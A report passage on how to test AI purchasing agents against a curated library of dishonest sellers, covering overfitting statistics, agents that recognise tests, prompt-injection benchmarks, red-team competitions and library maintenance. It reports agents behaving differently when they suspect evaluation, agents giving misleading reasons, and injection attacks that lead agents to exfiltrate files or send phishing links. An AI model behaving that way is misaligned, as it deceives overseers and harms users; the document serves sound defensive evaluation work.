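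Several participants said that their agents had scored markedly higher during development, which Smith and colleagues write may indicate overfitting to particular scenarios. But the organisers did not measure a drop, and the 0.426 is only a level, so it can't show whether there was overfitting. The evaluation may also have been harder, because some of its scenarios included uncooperative partners and some included agents from the five best submissions. The development partners were all meant to be cooperative.

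### Choosing among versions by score

A vendor can inflate its score without training on anything. Suppose it builds 50 versions of the purchasing agent with different instructions and memory settings, and each would pass exactly 90% of runs in the long term. The vendor gives each version 400 runs. The standard error of each score is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) = 0.015,

or 1.5 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the versions will score between 88.5% and 91.5%. A few will be luckier. In a normal distribution, the highest of 50 independent draws is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the best version will score about

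90% + 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 93.4%.

The vendor then advertises 93.4%, but its customers get 90%. The table shows the average inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of versions and runs.

| Versions tested | 400 runs each | 1,600 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

The vendor in this example hasn't chosen a bad version, since all 50 are equally good. If some were better, choosing by score would tend to find them, though the winner's score would usually still be somewhat too high. Choosing by score doesn't always go wrong in practice either. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked at the tuning of ordinary machine-learning models and found no overtuning in about 60% of the tuning runs. (A model is overtuned if further tuning raises its score on the data used for choosing but makes it worse on separate data.)

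Scoring the winning version only on fresh runs removes the effect of chance in the original runs, as it does when a vendor rechecks its worst partner. But some versions also happen to suit these 40 sellers better than they suit sellers in general, and rerunning them against the same sellers can't remove that advantage.

Suppose that a version's true pass rate against any one seller is typically about 5 points above or below what its general ability would predict, independently for each version and seller. Averaged over 40 sellers, these deviations mostly cancel, leaving about 5/√40 ≈ 0.8 points. The luckiest of 50 versions would still score about 1.8 points above what its general ability would predict. Repeating the test against the same sellers would not remove this advantage, and only a test against unfamiliar sellers would reveal it.

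### Why reused image tests held up

Machine-learning researchers have worried about overfitting to shared tests for years, because they choose among models by their scores on a few famous test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much overfitting this had caused. They built new versions of two image tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection process as closely as possible, and ran about a decade's worth of models on the new images.

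Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. If later models had won by adapting to the old images, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, it grew, as each extra point on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptation to the old ones was an unlikely explanation for the drop.

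*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found much the same in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but the private part decides the winner. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores matched closely across all submissions. Among the best submissions, any overfitting typically had an effect of less than one percentage point.

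These are the best reasons to think overfitting to a library won't be a serious problem, but the library would lack several of the conditions that probably protected the image tests from it.

One is size. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), test sets in machine learning typically have at least ten thousand items. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) gives the theoretical worst case, in which someone sees every earlier score and exploits it as well as possible. After i submissions to a test set of N items, the possible inflation grows in proportion to

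√(i/N).

The worst case is therefore about 16 times as large with 40 items as with 10,000, for the same number of submissions. Few vendors would come near it, because it requires a deliberate attack on the test set.

The exceptions on Kaggle suggest that 299 runs with each of 40 sellers provide far fewer than 11,960 independent test items. Public and private scores differed substantially among the top submissions in two competitions. One had a public test set of only 90 items. The other had about 4,000, but they all came from the brains of seven people, so Roelofs and colleagues treat its effective test set as very small too.

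The library's tests also have only two outcomes, pass and fail. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that a test set is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers, and ImageNet has a thousand. Kaggle contestants got back little more than a score, while a vendor that tests against public partners can read every message and the partner's code. Unlike the photographs given to a classifier, real adversaries can change their approach once they learn how an agent works.

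So the image studies are most reassuring when a vendor uses scores from many hidden partners to choose among a few versions of its agent. They provide little evidence about a vendor that spends months improving its agent against 40 sellers whose instructions it can read.

### When the agent recognises a test

Language models are fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best, so models released since may do even better.

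Asking the question may have helped, because an agent busy with a task may never check whether the seller is real. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked. But some models raise the possibility unasked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of tests where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

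The most relevant evidence for a library comes from agents that negotiate with one another. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates an office where personal agents divide up work for four employees. Two employees privately refuse to work with a particular colleague, but one of them will have to. When others ask these two employees' agents for reasons, each agent can reveal the secret, mislead the others, decline to explain, or give in.

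The researchers read the reasoning of all 350 agents in 70 runs with open-weight models. Ninety agents (26%) treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. One wrote, "The test probably wants me to: NOT reveal the Bob reason publicly." The rate was 74% and 68% for two DeepSeek models, and between 2% and 18% for the other five models.

Suspicion didn't clearly change what the agents did. Among agents with a secret to keep, 34 of the 41 that suspected a test (83%) gave false or misleading reasons, compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no awareness of a simulation (74%). Most of that small difference arose because the DeepSeek models were both more suspicious and more deceptive. Taraz and colleagues can rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

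*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments, in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by strengthening or weakening its sense of being tested. The size and direction of the change depended on the model. A purchasing agent that suspects a test might check the stock record more carefully than usual and score too well. It might also pay a doubtful invoice because it thinks the money isn't real, and look worse than it is.

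Searching the transcripts for words like "test" won't find every case. The same review describes a model that researchers trained to write code in one style during evaluations and another in normal use. The model sometimes switched styles without mentioning an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. The library's operators can't run that check on a vendor's agent without access to the model's internal activity.

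An agent's instructions may also affect how readily it suspects a test. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), the character whose description made it wary of exploitation complained most about being tested. A vendor that tells its purchasing agent to distrust sellers might also make it better at spotting tests. This evidence is weak because each character answered each item only once and suspicion grew over a single long conversation.

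Curators can remove some of the clues that a scenario is a test. Agents in the simulated office noticed that the clock moved forward whenever they used a tool, and they sometimes attributed odd details to the scenario's author. Other clues are there for good reasons. The ".example" web addresses prevent clashes with real companies, but any capable model can recognize them as placeholders. The library could keep the safe address in the network settings and show the agent an ordinary-looking name, provided the network blocks every route to the real site.

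A paired test checks this more directly by running the same sellers twice, once as usual and once with a sentence telling the agent that this is a test. If the agent passes 88% of the usual runs and 97% of the announced ones, it behaves better when it knows it is being tested. If it also correctly guesses that some of the usual runs are tests, its pass rate against real sellers could be below 88%. If the two rates are equal, either knowing makes little difference or the agent had already recognized the usual runs as tests.

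The agent may also recognise a particular partner, such as a wholesaler that makes false claims about its stock, instead of tests in general. To check, curators can change the wholesaler's name, products and wording but have it mislead the agent in the same way. A large drop in the pass rate would suggest that the agent had learned to spot this wholesaler rather than false claims about stock.

### Comparing the drop with an untuned agent

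Comparing an agent's scores on the public and held-out sets can help detect overfitting, but a lower held-out score may also mean that the held-out partners are harder, as the new images were. Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts, caused by adaptation to the old test, a difference in difficulty between the two tests, and chance. A single agent's scores can't separate the first two.

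An agent that nobody has tuned on the library can help, because its pass rate can drop only because of greater difficulty or chance. Suppose the vendor's agent and an untuned reference agent get these pass rates.

| | Public partners | Held-out partners | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's agent | 96% | 84% | 12 points |
| Reference agent | 90% | 86% | 4 points |

The reference agent's drop suggests that the held-out partners are about 4 points harder. The vendor's agent fell by 8 points more than that, and this excess drop is the estimate of overfitting. It combines four measured rates, each with its own error. With n independent runs behind each rate, the 95% margin is

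1.96 × √[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.14) / n].

With 200 runs per cell, this is about 8.6 points, so the true excess could be zero. With 800 runs, it is about 4.3 points, and the 8-point excess is clear.

That calculation treats every run as independent, which would be roughly right if each run used a different seller. With only ten sellers in each set, it is much too optimistic. The vendor's agent may be unusually good with one seller and unusually bad with another, for reasons unrelated to overfitting. If the held-out set happens to contain two sellers that exploit a weakness of the agent, its score on that set will be lower by chance, and more runs with those two sellers won't correct for this.

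Let τ be the standard deviation, across sellers, of the true difference between the two agents' pass rates. With J sellers in each set and r runs per seller for each agent, the margin becomes

1.96 × √[2τ²/J + 0.383/(J × r)],

where 0.383 is the sum of the four products in the earlier formula. More runs per seller shrink only the second term, while more sellers shrink both. The table assumes that τ is 10 points.

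| Sellers in each set | Runs per seller | Runs per cell | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 12.3 points |
| 10 | 80 | 800 | 9.8 points |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 6.1 points |
| 160 | 5 | 800 | 4.8 points |

With ten sellers in each set, the margin would stay near 8.8 points even with unlimited runs, so testers could never confirm an excess drop of 8. With 40 sellers, they could confirm it with the same 800 runs per cell that were too few with ten. But spreading the runs over more sellers conflicts with the advice to use 299 runs per partner to catch rare failures. Doing both requires a few runs with each of many partners to check for overfitting, and many runs with the partners that could do the most harm.

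The choice of reference agent matters too. In the CIFAR-10 results, weaker models lost more on the new images even though nobody had tuned them more heavily. On the line Recht and colleagues fitted, a model that scored 90% on the old test would lose about 10.6 points, and one that scored 96% would lose about 6.5. If the same pattern held for sellers, the vendor's agent should have dropped about 4 points less than the reference agent even without overfitting, so the excess of 8 would understate the overfitting. Nobody knows whether it does hold. Using several reference agents of different ability would be safer, because it would show how the drop changes with the score.

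The vendor's own build from before practice began is also a good baseline. Suppose that build passed 85% of public runs and 80% of held-out ones, and practice raised those rates to 96% and 84%. The agent has overfitted, because most of the 11-point gain on the public set doesn't carry over to the held-out set, but practice still made it better with unfamiliar sellers. The vendor should keep the new build and advertise the held-out rate of 84%.

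The comparison can't detect an agent that recognises tests in general. Such an agent would behave equally well with public and held-out partners, so the excess drop would be zero. The paired test with announced runs and records of how the agent treats real sellers after release are more useful in this case.

### What the remedies cost

Held-out partners are the main protection against training on the library, because a vendor can't train its agent against a seller it hasn't seen. But if the agent fails against a hidden seller, the vendor learns that something is wrong but not what to fix, though curators can help by naming the general type of failure.

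Hidden partners also don't stay hidden for long. Each run sends the seller's messages to the vendor's agent, and the vendor's harness may log them. Running the agent on the library's machines helps, unless the model runs on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can read its inputs. A held-out seller therefore loses some of its value as a test after a vendor's first run against it, even if the vendor never has its code.

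Limiting scored submissions reduces the inflation that comes from choosing among versions. With 400 runs per submission, cutting the number of submissions from 50 to 5 lowers the inflation from 3.4 points to 1.7. Quadrupling the runs would achieve the same reduction but take far more computing. However, a limit burdens vendors that release every week, and it does nothing about training on the public set. Large vendors can also get around it by building a private imitation of the held-out set and choosing among versions there, though the inflation would then carry over only to the extent that the imitation resembled the held-out set.

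Coarse feedback gives a vendor less to exploit in each submission. The library might report only whether the agent met the pass rule on the held-out set, or round its score to the nearest five points, so the vendor often can't tell a lucky version from an ordinary one. Statisticians have developed more careful versions that add noise to the answers. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents one of these, Thresholdout, as a way to check results repeatedly against the same hidden data. Previously, the only known safe approach was to collect new data each time.

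With only 40 partners, enough noise to protect the set could also hide real differences between agents. Coarse feedback also conflicts with publishing results for each partner. The curators can reduce this conflict by giving full detail on the public set and very little on the held-out set. If an agent fails badly against one hidden seller, the curators should probably tell the vendor anyway, because keeping customers from losing money to a known weakness matters more than protecting the test. They would then retire that seller from the hidden set.

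Rotation replaces hidden partners because they become less useful as tests with repeated use. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and demoting the old one to practice material after each round. For a library, this means publishing the used sellers and bringing in new ones. Vendors eventually get the full transcripts, which makes up for some of the earlier secrecy. However, scores from different rounds are no longer based on the same sellers. Running the reference agents in every round shows roughly how much the difficulty has changed.

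Generating new partners for each run limits overfitting the most. A program could draw a seller's goods, story, tone and trick from a large range, so no vendor would meet exactly the same seller twice. But random draws also add noise to the scores. If pass rates vary between sellers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 40 random sellers has a standard error of about 3.2 points before any other source of error. Two equally good agents tested on different draws could easily score several points apart. All vendors in a round should therefore face the same sellers, drawn only after every vendor has submitted its agent.

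Someone also has to check the generated sellers, because some may be honest by mistake or have no stock record for the agent to consult. A vendor can also overfit to the generator. If one language model writes all the dishonest sellers, they may share a style, and an agent could learn to recognise the style instead of the lies. Testing the agent against sellers hand-written by people who have never used the generator would reveal this, so some held-out partners are still needed, though fewer than without generation.

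The library could also build one partner after the vendor has finished, by freezing the submitted agent and giving an automatic search a fixed budget to find a seller that beats it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) compares a final adaptive attack, designed once the defence is fixed, to evaluating a model on test data. Results against this seller would be harder to compare between vendors, but it would be very hard to overfit to a seller that didn't exist when the vendor submitted its agent.

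A library could combine most of these measures fairly easily. Vendors would practise on the public set as often as they liked. For each release, they would get two scored submissions against 40 held-out sellers, and each submission would return a pass or fail and the excess drop. New sellers would be the main continuing expense. If the library ran four rounds a year and published a quarter of the held-out sellers after each, its builders would have to write and check 40 new ones a year.

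## Keeping the library current as new attacks appear

Keeping a library secret prevents vendors from overfitting to it, but does not prevent staleness. If the curators write 40 dishonest seller agents in January and keep them secret, those agents may still reveal far fewer failures a year later than they did at first.

Attackers keep finding methods that none of the 40 sellers uses. Purchasing agents also gain tools and memory, so an agent that could only pay invoices in January may be signing yearly contracts by December, and no seller in the old set tries to exploit that ability. Newer models stop falling for the old tricks, until every agent passes and the scores no longer distinguish between vendors.

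A stale library is hard to spot because failure rates fall both when attacks become outdated and when agents improve. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a hand-written prompt injection from AgentDojo, an open test framework developed at ETH Zurich. The injection succeeded in 43% to 88% of cases against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, depending on the type of task, but in 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. A vendor using Haiku would need to test new attacks to learn whether its agent resists injections in general or only this one.

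### What new attacks reveal

In January 2025, CAISI published an experiment that changed only the attacks. It used the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent as CAISI's test of repeated attempts. The experiment used AgentDojo, which plants injections among ordinary tasks in four simulated environments: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. The model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks and much better than the version before it.

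CAISI and red teamers from the UK's AI Security Institute developed new attacks using a random subset of the workspace tasks, then tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments.

The red teamers held some tasks back, so the 81% can't come from attacks that work only on the tasks they practised on. But they developed the attacks against this particular model, so the figure shows what a skilled team could do to this agent, not what an average attacker would achieve. A vendor that relied on the older attacks would have underestimated such a team's success rate by a factor of seven.

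CAISI staff also had to spend several days repairing and extending the framework. They fixed bugs in the existing scenarios and added tasks in which an attacker uses planted text to try to get the agent to run an untrusted program, send out the user's files in bulk, or email phishing links to everyone the user is meeting. To test the first of these, they had to give the agent a command line, because no attack text could have revealed that failure in an agent without one.

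Later work suggests that the jump from 11% to 81% wasn't peculiar to one model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They adapted the attacks to each defence using reinforcement learning, automatic search, gradient methods (which calculate how to change a text to make an attack more effective) and an online contest with over 500 people. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Fixed attacks had succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate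 rose from 2% to 96%.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, against the filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. Few fraudsters would have either advantage. The team also tested each defence on its own benchmark, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. But the work supports Nasr and colleagues' warning, which curators should take seriously, that defences reporting near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

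The attacker in *AutoDojo* has much less information. It doesn't know which defence the agent uses and sees only whether each attempt worked. The search starts with existing attacks and scores them by how many different user requests they hijack. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiment, then reads the ranking, suggests why some attacks failed and writes a new one, which joins the ranking. After six rounds, the search returns the best attack the model has written. The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

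| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | *AutoDojo* attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to clean the text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters out text that looks like an injection | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones did better. The PIGuard rate rose only to 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the DRIFT rate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's low score therefore seems to reflect real resistance, at least to an attacker with such a small budget.

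The defences that held up best limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise bad text, but they can make the agent less useful. DRIFT cut the share of ordinary tasks that a Haiku agent completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left more to the agent. With PIGuard in place, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified the whole action, but in 54.2% of cases where the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. A small firm might start by asking its purchasing agent to buy 40 chairs from a named shop, and a year later ask it to "sort out whatever the suppliers need". If the library still contains only precise orders, it will understate the firm's risk even if attackers have learned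 nothing new.

### The Gray Swan competitions

Competitions are one way to get a regular supply of new attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large one with help from several AI laboratories, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people spent three weeks attacking 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots, coding agents and agents that operate a computer. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user.

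Participants made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are more useful for ranking the models than for estimating the risk to a customer, because participants chose what to try and could reuse whatever had worked.

Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to complete a library. New methods may have appeared more slowly, though, because a participant can reuse one good trick in many scenarios. One template, which presented the exchange as a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

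Gray Swan later retested 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Only 44 of the retested attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, so the exact percentages are uncertain. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same asymmetry and suggests that attacks which transfer widely may exploit weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

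In Lambda's experiment, recorded attacks mostly failed on models other than the one they had beaten, so curators can't assume that an attack will transfer. If they can search for new attacks against only one agent, they should choose the strongest one available, because an attack that beats it is more likely to be a useful test for other agents.

Dziemian announced quarterly updates with new scenarios and the latest models. Five months later, in mid-August 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed no results from a further round. The previous large contest, which Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK institute, ended in April 2025 after some 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. A further round may have taken place without a published report, but the public record suggests that rounds are closer to yearly than quarterly.

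Vendors still use the collected attacks when there are no new rounds. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) includes results on a benchmark from the newer competition. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

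| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

This benchmark replaced Agent Red Teaming, which Anthropic dropped because Claude models had nearly saturated it, according to TechFeed. The older benchmark came from the 2025 contest, so it lasted about 15 months. It had been difficult. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, apparently the same one, succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts and 63% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts.

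Some of Claude's improvement may come from training on similar attacks, since laboratories receive the successful attacks on their own models. If so, Claude is slightly overfitted to the benchmark, which is also stale, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two effects.

### Planted text and partners that talk

Nearly all of this evidence concerns planted text, where the attacker and the agent never talk. A dishonest seller can hide the same kind of text in a quote or an invoice, so an agent that obeys instructions in a hotel review will probably also obey them in a seller's message. A fixed collection of sellers should also become outdated in the way a fixed collection of texts does, since it has no obvious extra protection.

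But planted-text tests reveal little about whether an agent can detect a lie. When the wholesaler lies about its stock, its message contains no hidden command, and the agent has permission to buy the chairs the user wants. A model that has learned to ignore commands in outside text may believe false claims about stock as readily as its predecessor did. Opus 5's improvement from 5.5% to 2.0% is therefore weak evidence about how it would respond to the wholesaler's lie.

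Defences that limit an agent's actions have a related gap. ROPE, one of the strongest in *AutoDojo*, lets an agent use a sensitive value, such as an account number, only if the value traces back to the user. A purchasing agent usually gets the account number from the seller, so its developer has to either block the payment or make an exception that a dishonest seller can also use.

A seller in a conversation also has more information than the attacker in *AutoDojo*, who must write one text that works for many unknown requests. The agent gains something too, because it can ask questions and check the answers. Success rates for planted text could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often dishonest sellers would succeed. Planted text that beats the strongest agent tends to beat weaker ones too, but it's unclear whether the same is true of conversational tricks. Curators will need contests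 and searches in which the attacker plays a seller from beginning to end.

### A quarterly refresh

Suppose the curators collect 60 reports of new attacks in one quarter: 12 from incidents, 18 from a contest and 30 from automated search. They need several sources because each misses some attacks. On a subset of their tests, Nasr and colleagues found that automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans because there were hundreds of them, but a library that relied on the search would have missed attacks that the humans found.

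The source of the attacks can change which agent looks safest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results from OpenAI's tests with text planted in outside content. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the benchmark from Gray Swan's competition, the order was reversed, and Luna's failure rate was more than twice Sol's. The two tests count attempts differently and the differences in OpenAI's results are small, but a customer looking for the safest model would pick Luna based on OpenAI's tests and Sol based on the benchmark.

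The curators next try to reproduce each report. They write a partner specification, build the seller and run it perhaps 20 times against the agent that originally failed. One success may have been luck, and incident reports often leave out something the attack depended on, such as a setting in the agent's memory. Suppose the curators can reproduce 41 of the 60 reports.

Many of the 41 will use the same trick in different words. Comparing their texts won't catch this, because two sellers can tell the same lie about a changed bank account without sharing a sentence. Instead, curators can fix the agent against one seller, for example by making it confirm new account numbers with the user, and then run the others against it. If the fix also stops another seller, the two probably exploit the same weakness, and the curators can keep the more realistic one. The fix must still allow honest purchases,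 because a very broad one, such as refusing all payments, would make every seller look like a duplicate. Suppose 17 distinct tricks remain.

Every remaining seller needs an honest counterpart and a failure criterion that someone can check in a log. Nasr and colleagues warn against letting a language model judge whether an attack succeeded, since the same kinds of trick can fool the judge, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. If three sellers only make the agent "sound too trusting", the curators should be able to say what harm follows before including them.

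The last check is to run the remaining 14 sellers against several agents built on different models. If four of them beat only the agent they came from, they would go to that agent's vendor, which can fix the problem and keep them for its own tests. The other ten would go into the next version, which is enough to replace a quarter of a 40-seller held-out set, as the rotation scheme requires.

The curators then release the version with a date, a list of changes and frozen copies of every partner. If someone later finds a mistake, they release a new version instead of correcting the old files.

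### Retiring partners and linking scores

The curators should remove a seller from the headline score when no current agent fails against it, because it then only lowers the average failure rate.

Anthropic could drop the older benchmark once its own models had nearly saturated it, but a shared library needs a stricter rule. Testers can learn little more about Opus 5 from the newer benchmark, for example, but they can still learn plenty about GPT-5.6 Luna. The curators might retire a seller only after agents from several vendors, running on different model families, have all produced clean results against it in two successive versions.

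Retired sellers should stay available as regression checks, because old failures can come back when a vendor changes its model, adds a tool or shortens its instructions to save money. A vendor that moved its agent from GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna could more than double its risk from planted text without changing its own code. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. A test with that result can't measure further improvement, but it can still show whether the next model is worse.

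Replacing easy sellers with hard ones lowers scores even if the agents being tested haven't changed. Testers can correct for this using the reference agents that run in every round, provided those agents use open-weight models and both the models and their harnesses stay frozen. Suppose three of the reference agents have these invented failure rates:

| Reference agent | Old version | New version | Change in the odds of failure |
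|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8% | × 2.1 |
| B | 10% | 18% | × 2.0 |
| C | 20% | 33% | × 2.0 |

The odds of failure are p/(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. Failure rates differ between the versions by 4 to 13 percentage points, but the odds roughly double on the new version for all three agents, so a single conversion is reasonable. If a vendor's new agent fails in 6% of runs on the new version, its odds are 0.06/0.94 ≈ 0.064. Half of that is 0.032, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 3.1% on the old version. If the vendor's previous agent failed 5% of the time on the old version, the vendor can say that the new agent is probably better, even though its raw score is worse.

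The conversion fails if the multipliers differ widely, for example if the odds double for A and rise tenfold for C. The new sellers would then be testing a different ability from the old ones, and the curators shouldn't convert scores. The conversion also fails when a new seller attacks a feature the reference agents lack. A reference agent without memory can't fall for a false note planted in its memory, so its results don't measure how hard that seller is. Scores for such sellers need a separate line in the report until the library has a reference agent with memory, which should then run alongside the older ones for at least two versions.

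### Estimating what the library misses

Testers can estimate how many failures nobody has found by comparing the results of two independent searches. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a vendor tests its agent against the library and finds 20 distinct failures. A fresh red team, which hasn't seen the library, attacks the same agent and finds 25, and 10 failures are on both lists. The red team found 10 of the library's 20, or half. If it also found half of all the failures that exist, its 25 are half of the total, which must be about 50. In general, with n₁ failures on one list, n₂ on the other and m on both, the estimated total is

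N ≈ (n₁ × n₂)/m = (20 × 25)/10 = 50.

The two lists together contain 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different failures, so about 15 remain unseen. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. Even if the method's assumptions hold, a standard calculation gives a 95% range for the total that runs from close to the 35 already known to about 63.

The estimate mainly assumes that the red team is no more or less likely to find a failure because the library also finds it. In practice, some failures are easy for everybody to find, which makes the overlap, m, too large and the estimate too low. The true number is therefore more likely to be above 15 than below it.

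The error can be large. Suppose the agent really has 100 failures, 25 of them easy and 75 hard. The library and the red team each find 15 of the easy ones. The library also finds 5 of the hard ones and the red team 10, so the lists have 20 and 25 entries as before. If chance alone decides which failures each finds within each group, the expected overlap is

25 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 75 × (5/75) × (10/75) ≈ 9.7.

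These counts look almost the same as in the first example and would again give an estimate of about 50 failures in all, but the true number unseen would be about 65 instead of 15.

The estimate can also be too high. The overlap shrinks if the red team has read the library and deliberately looks elsewhere, or if the curators fail to recognise that two entries describe the same failure. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither search could have found, such as those that appear only after months of dealing with the same supplier.

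The share of the red team's failures that the library caught is a simpler figure from the same exercise, and it may be more useful for comparing one year with the next. Here it was 10 of 25, or 40%. If a similar red team finds 25 failures in the vendor's agent a year later and the library catches only 5, or 20%, the library is probably going stale. With counts this small, some of the fall could be chance, so the curators should repeat the exercise on several agents before drawing that conclusion.

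### How often to refresh

Quarterly library versions come out less often than new models. VentureBeat dates the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28 May 2026, and the one for Opus 5 followed 57 days later. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 dates from 23 April, and GPT-5.6 was available for comparison when Anthropic published its Opus 5 results three months later. A vendor that updates its purchasing agent every 57 days makes about six releases a year, so with four library versions, at least two of those releases will be tested against the same sellers as the release before.

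A new model doesn't necessarily make a library out of date, however. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate within 15 attempts fell by more than half. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol it hardly changed, so the benchmark revealed failures in OpenAI's newer model about as well as in the older one. Curators should track how agents score rather than how many new models are released.

The age of the attacks also depends on how long the curators take to prepare a version. If they need six weeks after collecting the last report, the newest attack in the library is six weeks old on the day of release and 19 weeks old just before the next quarterly version, for an average of about 12 weeks. Releasing monthly would lower the average to about 8 weeks, as would keeping the quarterly schedule and cutting the preparation to two weeks.

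Preparing each library version faster would burden vendors much less than releasing versions more often. A full test takes 11,960 runs, so quarterly testing takes 47,840 runs a year and monthly testing takes 143,520. Small vendors would probably start skipping versions, and their scores would no longer be comparable with other vendors' scores.

Two weeks is too long to wait when a seller's trick is already costing customers money. In that case, the curators can send vendors a working version of the seller as soon as they have reproduced it, with a warning that they haven't finished the other checks. Vendors can test against it the same day. It should stay out of the headline score until the next dated version, because some vendors will have had weeks to prepare for it and others will have submitted their agents before it existed.

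## Who maintains the library and who may see its contents

An organisation has to receive each quarter's attack reports, reproduce the attacks and publish the next version of the library. It will also know what the hidden sellers do, so vendors will want to know who pays it and who can overrule its decisions.

### The maintainer's duties

A maintainer has six main jobs:

- accept new partners and vet them
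- hold the held-out set and record everyone who has seen it
- run the scored tests, or certify other organisations to run them
- settle disputes about partners and scores
- fix faults and tell vendors which results they affect
- pay for the computing

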